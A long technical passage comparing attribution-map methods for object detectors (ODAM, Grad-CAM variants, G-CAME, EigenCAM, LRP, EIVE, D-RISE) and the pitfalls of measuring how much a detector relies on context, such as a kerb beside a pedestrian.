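In *Explaining YOLO*, Kirchknopf, Slijepčević and colleagues (2022) made maps from one layer further back in Tiny YOLOv3, a smaller version of YOLOv3, using street scenes. The map for one person's class score still highlighted mostly people in general, and the map for the objectness score highlighted everything that might be an object.

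They also found that scaling each map separately to run from 0 to 1, as is usual, can mislead. The detector had mistaken white lettering on a red poster for a truck, and the scaled map made this look like a confident detection. When they scaled all the maps in the dataset together, the map's colours over the poster faded. An engineer comparing the kerb's brightness in the maps for several pedestrians needs a common scale for the same reason.

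### Keeping the gradient at each location

Multiplying each activation by its own gradient, as in the right-hand column of the table, keeps the spatial detail that averaging removes. Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) did this for YOLOv2 in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* and called the result DetGrad-CAM. For the right-most of three boats, Grad-CAM highlighted all three, while DetGrad-CAM concentrated on that boat. FullGrad-CAM, from *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (2023), also keeps the spatial detail.

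ODAM, the most widely compared method of this type, adds smoothing and extends the idea to the box. Zhao and Chan start from the assumption that any number Y in a detection is a weighted sum over channels and locations:

Y = Σₖ Σᵢⱼ wₖ(i, j) Aₖ(i, j)

Grad-CAM makes the same assumption with only one weight per channel. If Y has this form, the terms at one location add up to that location's contribution, and each weight equals the gradient there. Raw gradients are noisy, so ODAM blurs them with a Gaussian filter Φ whose width depends on the size of the predicted object:

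H(i, j) = ReLU( Σₖ Φ(∂Y/∂Aₖ)(i, j) × Aₖ(i, j) )

Zhao and Chan present ODAM as the first method to use a detector's internals to explain single detections, and they describe the 2019 work as still specific to the class rather than the object. This seems unfair to DetGrad-CAM, which uses the same formula as ODAM but without the blur.

ODAM is based on the assumption that evidence lies wherever the gradient isn't zero, to within the width of the blur. The blur can spread some of the map's weight from a pedestrian's feet onto the kerb beside them, so a thin rim of colour around an object is weak evidence that the detector used context.

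The weighted-sum assumption is a more serious problem. A gradient measures the effect of a slight change, but on the motorway the pavement is missing altogether. If either the pedestrian or the pavement alone would keep the score high, a small change to either barely affects the score, and both gradients can be close to zero. A map can therefore understate a cue whose complete removal would change the score.

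Y can be the class score or any of the four box coordinates. In Zhao and Chan's examples, maps for the class score concentrate on the middle of the object, and maps for the coordinates concentrate on its extremities. For a coordinate, which features ReLU keeps depends on what a larger value means. In FCOS, a one-stage detector from 2019, a larger value means a larger box, so ReLU keeps the features that push an edge outwards and removes those that pull it inwards.

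For two badly fitting surfboard boxes, the map for the right-hand edge highlighted a person's leg and the horizon. In a different kind of error, the detector reported a motorcycle on top of a person repairing a wheel, and the class map showed that the evidence came from two motorcycles parked nearby.

An ODAM map takes about 2 milliseconds per detection, according to Zhao and Chan, while D-RISE with 5,000 masks takes about 3 minutes per image on the same detector. Xiang and colleagues found that ODAM took much longer on transformer detectors, from 0.17 to 0.25 seconds per object. Their longer times are probably due in part to computing gradients all the way back to the last stage of the backbone, the part of the network that first processes the image. Even so, ODAM was about a hundred times faster than D-RISE with 2,000 masks. ODAM also usually places far more of its attribution inside the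 box than D-RISE does for the same detection.

Many detectors compute a candidate at every location, so when one misses an object, the engineer can take the gradient from a low-scoring candidate nearby. Petsiuk and colleagues argue that gradient methods can't explain a missed object because there is no output to start from, but that is true of the final list of boxes, not of these candidates. *DExT* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2022) did something similar with half-trained detectors that did not yet return any boxes, taking the gradient from the candidate that would later become the detection.

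### What the choice of layer hides

All the maps so far colour cells of a feature map and then stretch them over the image. This assumes that a cell's activation comes from the pixels underneath it, but in a late layer a cell's receptive field may cover much of the street. If the network has already mixed information about the kerb's edge into the activation at the pedestrian, the map colours the pedestrian even if the detector is relying on the kerb.

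Late layers also limit how far from the object a map can reach. Each 3 × 3 convolution between the chosen layer and the output extends the reach by one cell in every direction. With five such convolutions, only activations within five cells of the detection's grid location can affect the detection directly, or about 80 pixels if each cell is 16 pixels wide. A camera logo further away could influence the detection only through earlier layers, and the map would show no colour on the logo.

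Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN have a sharper cut-off. The second stage computes the class score from features inside the proposed region, as Yamauchi (2024) notes in *Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM++*. At the layer from which the detector cuts this region, the gradient of the class score is zero or nearly zero everywhere outside the region. A map from that layer that is blank outside the region therefore reflects the architecture and is little evidence of whether the detector relies on the surroundings.

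Starting from an earlier layer reduces both problems but gives messier maps. When Zhao and Chan compared layers, the later ones gave smoother maps that concentrated more on the object. For a shortcut test, it makes more sense to make maps at several depths and record the layer used for each than to choose the smoothest maps, as one might for a presentation.

### Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM

Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM keeps Grad-CAM's average weight and multiplies each channel by a second map, Sₖ, that restores location:

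L = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aₖ × Sₖ )

Sₖ = |∂y/∂Aₖ| / max |∂y/∂Aₖ|

Sₖ ranges from 0 to 1 and is highest where the channel's gradient is largest in magnitude. In the two-pedestrian example, applying it removes the right pedestrian and the nine unused kerb locations, leaving values of 0.005 for the target pedestrian and 0.001 for the kerb at their feet. Multiplying gradients and activations directly gives the same five-to-one ratio.

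The two approaches can treat negative gradients differently. Suppose a channel is active at both the pedestrian and the kerb, with a gradient of +0.5 at the pedestrian and −0.1 at the kerb. The kerb lowers the score, so an unblurred ODAM map gives it zero. In Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM, the average weight is positive and Sₖ doesn't depend on the gradient's sign, so the kerb appears as support for the detection.

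Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad consider it an advantage that this method can highlight only the object even when the model has used the surroundings. That would be a defect in a shortcut test, but the formula does not make it inevitable. A piece of kerb with a large gradient is still highlighted, provided the chosen layer can show it.

The ++ version changes how the channels get their weights. A plain average favours patterns that cover a large area, and in Yamauchi's example of a teddy bear, the original method highlighted little more than the nose. The ++ version adds up only the positive gradients and gives each location its own coefficient, which brought out the eyes and ears as well. To derive the coefficients, Yamauchi assumes that the score depends only on activations inside a mask M:

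y = Σₖ wₖ Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j) M(i, j)

The mask M is 1 in the proposed region (or in the default reference box, for one-stage detectors) and 0 elsewhere. It describes the second stage of Faster R-CNN reasonably well, but it fits less well when a network's score also depends on features outside the reference box. The mask affects only the channel weights, so the finished map can still include the surroundings. On Faster R-CNN, the share of the map inside the object's box was nearly the same for the ++ version (74%), the original (73%) and ODAM (74%).

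### A window around the object

G-CAME does cut out the surroundings. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *G-CAME*, designed it mainly for YOLOX, a one-stage detector from 2021. YOLOX makes its predictions with 1 × 1 convolutions, so the gradient at the last feature map is nonzero at only one location. G-CAME takes this as the object's centre and places a Gaussian window over it:

G(i, j) = exp( −d² / 2σ² )

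Here d is the distance from the centre in cells, and the window's highest value has been rescaled to 1. G-CAME then multiplies every weighted channel by the window:

L = ReLU( Σ₊ G αₖAₖ − Σ₋ G αₖAₖ )

The sum marked + covers channels whose average gradient is positive, and the sum marked − covers those whose average is negative. Read literally, the formula subtracts terms whose weights are already negative, so they add to the map. The map would then colour a pattern that lowers the score as if the pattern raised it.

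The window has a greater effect on a shortcut test. With σ equal to three cells, a location three cells from the centre keeps 61% of its value, one at six cells keeps 14%, and one at nine cells keeps 1%. If the cells are 16 pixels wide, nine cells are 144 pixels. Evidence farther away than that nearly disappears from the map, however much the detector relies on it. Nguyen and colleagues say the window is meant to remove regions unrelated to the object, but the formula doesn't test whether they are unrelated.

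The width of the window is set by σ, which is calculated from the average gradient, the size of the feature map and its scale relative to the image. The formula doesn't directly include the size of the detected box, so the window may extend past a thin pedestrian and cut off the ends of a bus.

G-CAME can also highlight nearby context that the detector doesn't use, because it still relies on Grad-CAM's averaged weights. If the pedestrian on the right in the earlier example is six cells from the target, they appear at 14% of the target's brightness despite having no influence. On COCO, 67% of a G-CAME map lay inside the object's box, compared with 18% for D-RISE. Nguyen and colleagues interpret this as a sign of less noise, but a window over the object would raise the figure for any detector, including one that relied heavily on the background.

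G-CAME takes about half a second per object. It may be useful for showing which parts of an object matter to the detector, but a map with no colour on the object's surroundings is not evidence that the detector ignores them.

### EigenCAM and the missing target

EigenCAM needs no gradients and makes no reference to any detection. It arranges one layer's activations in a matrix A, with a row for each location and a column for each channel. It then finds the first right singular vector v₁, the mixture of channels that accounts for most of the activation across the image, and uses the following as the map:

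L = A v₁

No class, box or score appears in this formula, so 20 pedestrians and a parked car all get the same map. The map is quick and easy to produce for a new detector because it needs only one ordinary run of the network. But a high activation shows that a pattern is present, not that the detector uses it. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues make this point about activations in general in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*. In an image of a horse, the most active channels may respond to the rider, or to something that plays no part in any detection.

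EigenCAM relies on the assumption that the strongest common pattern in a layer is the important one. A kerb could be bright in the map because the network responds to long edges, even if no pedestrian detection depends on the kerb. It could also be dark and still matter to a detection, if its channels contribute little to v₁. EigenCAM can therefore give a rough picture of what the layer responds to, but it can't show whether a detection relies on a shortcut.

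### Tracing the score back to the pixels

Some methods avoid choosing a layer by taking gradients with respect to the input pixels. DExT, a toolkit by Padmanabhan and colleagues, uses these gradients to make five maps for each detection, one for the class score and one each for the left, top, right and bottom of the box. Like Grad-CAM, it uses the class score before it is converted into a probability. It converts the box offsets into image coordinates before taking their gradients.

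DExT offers several ways to clean up the map. Guided backpropagation blocks negative gradients during the backward pass. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, which helps when the score has levelled off. SmoothGrad averages the maps from many slightly noisy copies of the image.

These methods can highlight any pixel that can affect the output, even one far from the object, such as part of a logo in the corner. But it is hard to tell real evidence from texture in the map. DExT's maps for Faster R-CNN had a sharp checkerboard pattern, and those for SSD, a one-stage detector, changed in texture when the backbone changed.

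A map can also support more than one explanation of an error. When EfficientDet-D0 labelled a dog as a cat, Padmanabhan and colleagues saw a long, cat-like tail in the map and suggested that the model had detected a tail that wasn't there. But the map also highlighted background stripes along the edge of the dog's body, so the detector may have used the background instead.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) replaces the gradient with a rule for sharing out the score. Dreyer and colleagues start with the class score of one chosen box and set every other output to zero. At each layer, the relevance Rⱼ of unit j passes back to the units i that feed it, in proportion to their contributions zᵢⱼ:

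Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ

Here zⱼ is the sum of all the contributions to unit j. If a unit with relevance 0.8 receives contributions of 3 from the head and 1 from the kerb, the head gets a relevance of 0.6 and the kerb gets 0.2. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, down to the pixels.

The basic rule is unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If the head contributes 5 and the kerb −4, their sum is 1, and the 0.8 is split into shares of 4.0 and −3.2. Practical versions of LRP change the rule to prevent this. LRP-z+, for example, counts only positive contributions, so the head gets the full 0.8. This gives a steadier map but hides any surroundings that counted against the detection.

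LRP assumes that dividing credit proportionally is fair, but not that the evidence is near the object. It needs a suitable rule for every type of layer, so applying it to a new architecture takes extra work. Padmanabhan and colleagues describe an earlier version for SSD that explains the class and the box coordinates separately.

Dreyer and colleagues report that a map takes seconds to compute. Their extension, L-CRP, passes relevance through one channel at a time, so it can separate the attribution of an animal's skin pattern from that of the water behind it. In their comparison, L-CRP matched measured sensitivity to the background more closely than Grad-CAM and Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM did.

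### Attention maps in detection transformers

In DETR and related detectors, each decoder slot already has a set of attention weights over the image. EIVE turns these weights into a map without a backward pass.

Given a target box and class, Xiang and colleagues pick the slot in the last decoder layer with the highest product of class probability and IoU with the target. They then collect that slot's attention map Mₗ from each of the six decoder layers and weight each layer by the same product (w̄ₗ, rescaled to add up to 1). Finally, they combine an arithmetic and a geometric mean:

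S = √( arithmetic × geometric )

arithmetic = Σₗ w̄ₗ Mₗ

geometric = exp( Σₗ w̄ₗ log Mₗ )

The geometric mean is low if a location gets little attention in most layers. Suppose the six layers have equal weights, and the pedestrian's chest gets 0.1 in every layer, while the kerb gets 0.6 in one and 0.001 in the other five. Both have an arithmetic mean of about 0.1, but in the final map the chest keeps 0.1 and the kerb falls to about 0.003.

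Xiang and colleagues intend this effect, which they describe as suppressing unstable background responses and scattered context. They assume that attention repeated across layers belongs to the object. But a detector might well extract information about the kerb in one early layer and use it in later layers.

With Deformable DETR on COCO, a plain average of the layers put 25% of the map on context outside the object's box, while the full combination put 8% there. On Cityscapes street scenes, the share fell from 38% to 14%. The detector and its attention weights were the same in both cases, yet an engineer using the full combination's maps would conclude that the detector relied on context far less than the plain average suggests.

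When Xiang and colleagues examined misclassifications, they skipped the combining step and looked only at the last layer. In one case, DETR had labelled a person as a bed, and its attention had spread to a quilt, a pillow and a wooden board. Skipping the combining step also seems better for finding shortcuts, preferably with a separate map for each layer.

Attention weights measure how much a slot reads from a location, but not what effect that information has. Padmanabhan and colleagues cite work that found them unreliable as indicators of important regions. DETR's encoder also mixes information from across the whole image before the decoder reads it, so a slot that attends only to the pedestrian may still receive information about the pavement.

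EIVE took 0.04 to 0.08 seconds per object on COCO, about a third of ODAM's time on the same detectors. That saving is useful for a large survey of detections but hardly matters when checking a few suspicious ones.

### Training a detector to keep its maps on the object

ODAM maps can still leak onto neighbouring people in a crowd. Zhao and Chan propose a training method, Odam-Train, that changes the detector to reduce this. During training it makes an ODAM map for every candidate box matched to an object, and takes the map of the best-fitting candidate, H_best, as a reference. It then adds two penalties to the usual training loss:

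consistency = −Σ log cos(H_best, H_same)

separation = −Σ log( 1 − cos(H_best, H_other) )

H_same is the map of another candidate for the same object, and H_other is the map of a candidate for a different object. The cosine is close to 1 for maps of the same shape, so the penalties make maps of one object more similar and maps of different objects less similar. The separation penalty also discourages the maps of two pedestrians from both highlighting a stretch of kerb they share.

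Odam-Train raised the share of FCOS's maps inside the object's box from 73% to 80% on COCO. AP on crowded photographs changed by no more than 0.3 points. But the maps became slightly less faithful. The insertion score fell from 50.3 to 46.7 and the deletion score rose from 72.7 to 74.5. Zhao and Chan say there seems to be a trade-off, since a map that separates objects well has to leave out context, and they leave managing the trade-off to future work.

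To test for a shortcut, the engineer must therefore examine the exact detector that will go into the car, because maps from a version retrained with Odam-Train don't describe the original. If the car will use the retrained version, its ODAM maps are weaker evidence than usual, because training rewarded it for producing maps of this kind. The detector may have stopped using the kerb, or it may still use it in a way that ODAM doesn't pick up.

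Only a test of the detector's behaviour can separate these possibilities. Saha and colleagues ran one for a similar method, which penalises YOLOv2 during training for gradients outside the object's box. They designed patches for the top-left corner of the image, away from the objects, that made the detector miss a chosen class. The patches cut the original detector's mAP from 76.9% to 56.2%. New patches designed against the retrained detector cut its mAP from 76.1% to 64.8%. The penalty therefore made the detector harder to mislead from a distance, with little loss of accuracy, but a patch in the corner could still lower mAP considerably.

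EIVE also includes a training penalty that discourages attention far from the box. The penalty raised Deformable DETR's mAP on COCO from 38.2% to 39.6% and the share of the map inside the box from 79% to 94%. The accuracy gain suggests that some of the discarded attention was unhelpful, but an ordinary test set like COCO's can't show whether the detector would also perform better without familiar surroundings.

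### Choosing a method

For a cue close to the object, such as a kerb at a pedestrian's feet, ODAM maps from more than one layer are a reasonable start and take little compute. For a distant cue, LRP or masking is safer. The table's entries apply to the usual settings, and D-RISE is included for comparison.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Specific to one detection? | Can it show distant context? |
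|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-RISE | Inputs and outputs | Seconds to minutes per image | Yes | Yes, with enough masks |
| Grad-CAM | Activations and gradients | About 0.2 s per object | No | Yes, but mixed with evidence for other objects |
| DetGrad-CAM, ODAM | Activations and gradients | 0.002 to 0.25 s per object (ODAM) | Yes | Depends on the layer; not from the late layers of two-stage detectors |
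| Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM and ++ | Activations and gradients | One backward pass per object | Yes | Same limits as ODAM |
| G-CAME | Activations and gradients | About 0.5 s per object | Mostly; close neighbours can leak in | No, the window removes it |
| EigenCAM | Activations | One run per image | No | Shows strong activations, used or not |
| DExT | Gradients back to the pixels | One or many backward passes per output | Yes | Yes, but with noise |
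| LRP | Weights, activations and a rule for each layer type | Seconds per object | Yes | Yes |
| EIVE | Attention weights of a DETR-type detector | 0.04 to 0.08 s per object | Yes | Weakly, because combining the layers suppresses it |

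## Measuring how much of a map lies outside the object, and why methods disagree

An engineer can judge a single map by eye, but comparing two detectors or checking ten thousand pedestrians takes a number. The most direct one is the context score:

context score = positive attribution outside the object / all positive attribution

A score of 0 means the whole map lies on the object, and a score of 1 means none of it does. Dreyer and colleagues define the score for single channels of a network, but the formula works just as well for a whole map. For a set of images, they score each image separately and average the results, so a faint map counts as much as a strong one.

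The pointing game is a cruder measure that counts a hit if the highest point of the map lies inside the object. Its score is the percentage of hits. A map whose peak is on a pedestrian's head counts as a hit even if 90% of its attribution is on the road. The energy-based pointing game divides the sum of the values inside the object by the total for the whole map. If the map has no negative values, this is 1 minus the context score, so any paper that reports it also gives the share of attribution outside the object.

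These definitions leave several choices open, and some of them change the result more than a change of detector would.

### Box, outline or margin

A box around a pedestrian also contains background, such as the gap between the legs and the strip of kerb behind the feet. If the score uses the box, attribution on that strip counts as attribution on the person, which makes the box a poor choice for testing whether the detector relies on the kerb. Boxes can also contain other people. In CrowdHuman, a collection of crowded photographs, the annotators drew each box around the full person, even where somebody else stands in front.

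A bounding box usually includes some background, which an outline of the object excludes. For FCOS on COCO, Zhao and Chan found 73.1% of ODAM's attribution inside the boxes but 57.1% inside the outlines. The same maps therefore have a context score of 0.27 with boxes and 0.43 with outlines.

Comparing a map with an object's outline is difficult because maps are blurry. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, point out that a map can't show detail finer than one cell of the feature map it comes from. They argue that an object should span at least two cells in each direction, or about four in total, before a map from a single layer can reliably peak inside it. In their brain scans, pituitary tumours filled 0.9 of a cell on average in the deepest layer. Maps from Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, peaked inside these tumours 0.7% of the time.

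In a layer with 32-pixel cells, a pedestrian 40 pixels wide and 100 tall covers an area of 3.9 cells but is only 1.25 cells wide. Attribution for the person will therefore spill onto the pavement on both sides, whatever the detector relies on.

It seems better to report separate figures for the attribution on the object, in a margin about one cell wide around its outline, and beyond that margin than to exclude the margin from the score. The kerb at the pedestrian's feet lies in the margin, so excluding it would also hide the suspected shortcut. If most of the attribution outside the object is in the margin, the map is too coarse to separate the kerb from the shoes, and the engineer needs a finer one.

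### Object size and negative values

Small objects get high context scores almost automatically. The same pedestrian fills 0.43% of a 1280 × 720 frame, so an even map would have a context score of 0.996. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues correct for this by dividing the share of the map inside the object by the object's share of the image area. They call this ratio the lift, and it is 1 for an even map. If 20% of a map lies on the pedestrian, the context score is still high, at 0.80, but the lift is 46.

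The lift can't exceed 1 divided by the object's share of the area. In the PASCAL VOC photographs that Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues used, the annotated boxes cover 44% of the image on average, and a perfect map for an object of that size reaches only 2.25. Because the limit depends on the object's size, lifts for near and distant pedestrians are hard to compare. Most of a map can also lie outside the object even when the lift is high. On the brain scans, the best method had a median lift of 2.3, but the median share of its attribution inside the tumour was only 4.8%.

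The choice of measure can change a study's conclusion. In *Lost in Context*, Adhikari, Kumar and colleagues (2024) applied several gradient and activation methods to image classifiers. The share of attribution on the context was about the same for objects filling 30 to 50% of the image as for those filling less than 20%. They concluded that object size alone doesn't predict how much a model depends on context. In terms of lift, the same result means the maps were much more concentrated on the small objects.

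The context score also depends on how negative values are counted. Suppose a map gives the pedestrian +6 and the kerb −2. Dreyer and colleagues count only positive values, which gives a context score of 0%. Using absolute values gives 25%. Adding the signed values gives −2 out of 4, or −50%, which isn't a meaningful share.

The positive-only rule suits the question of what supported a detection, but it can miss context that lowers a score. A detector that gives people lower scores when they stand near a kerb depends on kerbs, yet its context score could be zero. Reporting positive and negative attribution outside the object separately would reveal this, except with methods such as Grad-CAM and ODAM, which end in a ReLU that discards the negative part. Rescaling a signed map from 0 to 1 before scoring it is a mistake because pixels that contributed nothing can get positive values. In the example,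 they would move from 0 to 0.25, and they may make up most of the image.

### Average maps and the tap above the sink

A context score shows how much attribution lies outside the object but not where. To find patterns across a whole class, Petsiuk and colleagues made average maps. They cropped the D-RISE map for every detection of the class, keeping some of the surroundings, then normalised the crops, resized them to the average size for that class and averaged them. Next to some of these maps they showed the average of the photographs, which helps to distinguish what usually surrounds an object from what the detector uses.

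For people, the upper body mattered more than the rest. For giraffes, the attribution covered the whole body, and the average map showed animals facing both ways. For sinks, attribution was strong above the box, where the unlabelled tap usually is.

If the annotators had included the tap in their sink boxes, the same detector with the same maps would have had a lower context score for sinks. A high score for a class is therefore a reason to check the average map and the labelling instructions before suspecting a shortcut.

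Averaging works when a cue keeps the same position relative to the box, as a kerb under pedestrians' feet does. It would blur a camera logo in the corner of the frame, because the logo's distance and direction from the box differ for every pedestrian. Averaging also weakens a cue that the detector uses in only one image out of twenty. The spread of the individual context scores is useful alongside the average map, because a small group of very high scores may point to such a cue.

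Computing the averages per class also matters. Dreyer and colleagues found a channel in the one-stage detector YOLOv6 that responds to a wave-like texture in blankets on beds, birds' feathers and the water around boats. This texture is part of the object for a bird but context for a boat, so a context score averaged over all classes would mix the two.

### The background level in D-RISE maps

The background level in raw D-RISE maps is a trap for anyone who computes a context score from them. If a pixel x is visible in a fraction p of the N masks, its value is, on average:

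H(x) = N × p × (mean weight of the masks that show x)

*Explaining by Removing* (2020), which puts many attribution methods into one framework, describes RISE as giving each pixel the mean score over the masks that leave it visible. Neither RISE nor D-RISE compares this mean with the mean for the masks that hide the pixel.

If x has no influence on the detection, the masks that show it have the same mean weight, w̄, as all the others. Its value is then N × p × w̄, which is well above zero, and every patch of sky, tarmac and wall gets this background level.

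The table shows the effect on the context score in the example with only a pedestrian and a kerb, both for the detector that hardly uses the kerb and for the one that needs it. "Raw" is the D-RISE value, and "difference" is the sum of the weights with the region visible minus the sum with it hidden.

| Detector | Value | Pedestrian | Kerb | Share on the kerb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly uses the kerb | Raw | 1.42 | 0.77 | 35% |
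| Hardly uses the kerb | Difference | 1.34 | 0.04 | 3% |
| Needs the kerb | Raw | 0.92 | 0.77 | 46% |
| Needs the kerb | Difference | 0.84 | 0.54 | 39% |

The raw share overstates context reliance for a detector that hardly uses the kerb, scoring it at 35%, and understates the increase for a detector that fails without the kerb, scoring it only 11 points higher. The difference rises from 3% for the first detector to 39% for the second.

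Real images are worse, because the background covers most of the frame. If an object fills a fraction a of the image at k times the background level, and nothing else has any influence, its share of the map is:

share inside = ka / (ka + 1 − a)

With the usual settings, no pixel in a D-RISE map can exceed twice the background level. A pixel's value can't be higher than the sum of all the weights, and when p is 0.5, the background level is half that sum. An object that fills 2% of the image therefore holds at most 4% of the map's total, so even a detector that uses nothing except the object would get a raw context score of at least 0.96. Correcting for object size doesn't solve the problem, because the lift of such a map is always below 2.

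The correction needs no further runs of the detector. For masks of zeros and ones, it is enough to subtract the mean weight with the pixel hidden from the mean weight with it visible. D-RISE's masks also contain values in between, and the following formula covers both cases:

D(x) = Cov(w, M(x)) / Var(M(x))

This is the slope of a line fitted to the weights as a function of the mask's value at x. A pixel with no influence gets zero, apart from noise.

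The noise still matters because it comes from so many pixels. Take the object that fills 2% of the image at three times the background level. After the subtraction, it is at twice that level. Suppose random variation between masks moves the other pixels up or down by 3% of the background level (one standard deviation). The context score counts only the pixels that moved up, and they alone bring it to about 23%. Adding signed values over a large region cancels most of this noise. Running D-RISE again with new masks shows how much of the remainder is repeatable.

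The usual rescaling from 0 to 1 subtracts the lowest value in the map, which is not a safe substitute. If one pixel lies 10% below the background level, the rest of the background keeps that 10%. In the same example, 70% of the map would then lie outside the object.

Methods without this problem can also assign attribution to regions that carry no information. Adhikari and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of photographs with black, noise or an average colour, and still found about 30% of the attribution outside the object. Some of this is probably blur across the object's outline, and the edge between an object and a black background may itself be a cue. Even so, a context score of 0.3 from one of these methods is weak evidence that the detector relies on context. An engineer can measure this baseline for a given detector and method by scoring a few objects on blank backgrounds.

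### ODAM and D-RISE on the same detections

The ODAM paper reports one of the clearest disagreements between two methods. Zhao and Chan used FCOS and explained only detections that fitted the object well, with an IoU above 0.9. The table gives the share of each method's attribution inside the box and how often the map's highest point was inside it.

| Method | COCO, share inside | COCO, peak inside | CrowdHuman, share inside | CrowdHuman, peak inside |
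|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODAM | 73.1% | 91.9% | 79.5% | 95.5% |
| D-RISE | 17.4% | 82.6% | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| Grad-CAM | 20.7% | 26.7% | 9.7% | 15.7% |

Taken at face value, ODAM's maps show a detector relying mainly on the object, while D-RISE's maps show the same detector relying mainly on the surroundings.

On COCO, the two methods' results differ much less for the peak than for the total. A background level would produce this pattern, since adding a constant to a map leaves the peak where it is but moves most of the total outside the object. Zhao and Chan used D-RISE's usual mask settings, but they don't state how they normalised the maps or whether they subtracted a background level, so it is likely but unconfirmed that a background level contributed to the gap.

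The size of the figure is also consistent with this explanation. With p = 0.5 and no subtraction, a D-RISE map of a detector that used only the object would score 17.4% if the object filled about a tenth of the image. Nguyen and colleagues also used COCO in their G-CAME comparison and got almost the same figure for D-RISE, 18%.

Zhao and Chan also measured the overlap (IoU) between each map, cut off at various thresholds, and the object's outline. ODAM's highest IoU was 0.421, at a threshold of 0.1, and D-RISE's was 0.249, at a threshold of 0.7. They took D-RISE's low overlap at small thresholds as a sign that its maps contain a lot of attribution outside the object. A background at about half the map's maximum would also produce low overlap, because any threshold below it selects nearly the whole image.

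The background level can't be the whole explanation on CrowdHuman, where D-RISE's peak is also in the wrong place. Zhao and Chan attribute this to D-RISE's weakness on datasets with only one category, such as CrowdHuman. If the weights hardly vary, the map is almost flat and its peak is wherever the noise is highest. Both percentages would then be close to the object's share of the image area, and therefore to each other, as 1.7% and 1.5% are.

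A third figure supports the same conclusion. Of the D-RISE attribution that fell on people in CrowdHuman images, 95.3% fell on people other than the target. The images contain 22.6 people on average, so a flat map over people of equal size would give 96%. However, volunteers shown D-RISE maps of CrowdHuman images picked out the right person 61% of the time. This would be very unlikely with flat maps, so at least some of the maps must have contained information about which person was the target.

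The ODAM figures also depend on how the maps were made. Zhao and Chan took the maps from a late layer, which can hide distant context, and explained only the confidence score, while D-RISE explains the box and the class together. So 73.1% may overstate how much FCOS relies on the object. On deletion scores, which depend only on the order of the pixels, the two methods were almost equal (72.7 for ODAM and 73.4 for D-RISE).

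Figures from different datasets are even harder to compare. On PASCAL VOC, with Faster R-CNN, Grad-CAM placed 63% of its attribution inside the box, three times its share on COCO with FCOS. Grad-CAM has the same weakness in both cases, but more of any map falls inside the box when the object is large.

### Rewarding maps for staying on the object

Papers that introduce attribution methods usually treat a high share of attribution inside the object as a sign of quality. This makes sense only if the model uses the object and nothing else. In their earlier work on RISE, Petsiuk and colleagues gave the example of a classifier that recognises a car partly by the road. A correct map would highlight the road and therefore get a lower localisation score.

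An engineer who chooses the attribution method with the best localisation score for a shortcut test is choosing the one least likely to highlight context. If its maps then show no context, that may be due more to the choice of method than to the detector.

The same selection can happen inside a method. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues chose their layers and other settings using a combination of three localisation measures. Their method keeps only the strongest patterns in the gradient, the first of which contains 30 to 35% of the gradient's energy. At a single layer, the reduced version localised tumours better than the full gradient, with a lift of 2.19 against 2.02. They acknowledge that this sacrifices some fidelity to the gradient for concentration. With EIVE, Xiang and colleagues train the detector itself to concentrate its attention.

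Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues also describe a case where a low localisation score may be correct. Gliomas and meningiomas, two kinds of brain tumour, covered similar areas in their scans, but the median lift was 1.73 for gliomas and 4.20 for meningiomas. Gliomas have indistinct edges and swelling around them, so the classifier may well have used signs outside the annotated tumour, though the researchers didn't test this explanation.

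Asking people which map looks better doesn't remove the circularity. In Zhao and Chan's survey, 40 people ranked four maps of each detection by how reasonably they explained it, and ODAM came first 54% of the time, against 35% for D-RISE. People expect a dog detector to look at the dog, so a map that meets this expectation will seem reasonable whether or not it shows what the detector used.

The context score is safer for comparing detectors than for comparing methods. When the method, layer and region are fixed, any bias the method has against context affects both models, though not necessarily to the same degree. Adhikari and colleagues used Score-CAM on two classifiers with the same architecture. The one trained on less varied data had a context share above 60%, while the other stayed below 40%. Changing the backgrounds lowered their accuracy by an average of 14.9 and 10.0 points, respectively.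 The model with the higher context share therefore lost more accuracy, but two models are too few to establish a rule.

### Disagreement beyond object detectors

Disagreement between attribution methods is common in machine learning. Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed data scientists, and 84% said they encountered it in their daily work. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanation methods part of a model's training. Agreement that a model was trained to produce is weaker evidence than agreement that arises without such training, for the same reason that ODAM maps are weaker evidence after Odam-Train.

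Some methods disagree because they measure different things. Zhao and Chan compared ODAM with the attention weights in DETR's encoder, which show what the network reads rather than what it uses. For a remote control, the attention covered more of the surroundings than ODAM's class map did.

Other disagreements arise because more than one answer is correct. In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) trained models on small logical problems, where they could work out which inputs were relevant. Suppose a detector finds a person if it sees either the legs or the kerb. A map of the least evidence sufficient for the detection would show one of them, and a map of all the relevant evidence would show both. Both maps would be correct, but their context scores would be very different.

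Schwenke and Atzmueller found that none of the methods they analysed captured all the necessary information in every scenario. Many gave irrelevant inputs a score above zero, so they recommend including an input known to be irrelevant and using its score as the baseline. They also question whether a value of 8 means twice the relevance of a value of 4, which a context score assumes whenever it adds up values, and whether a 5 means the same in different samples. Their models were far simpler than a detector, but a method that fails on a two-input logical rule deserves little trust on a street scene without further checks.

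Attribution methods also have mathematical limits. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the difference between the model's score for the image and its score for a reference, such as a blank image. It is linear if the map for the sum of two models is the sum of their maps. Integrated gradients has both properties.

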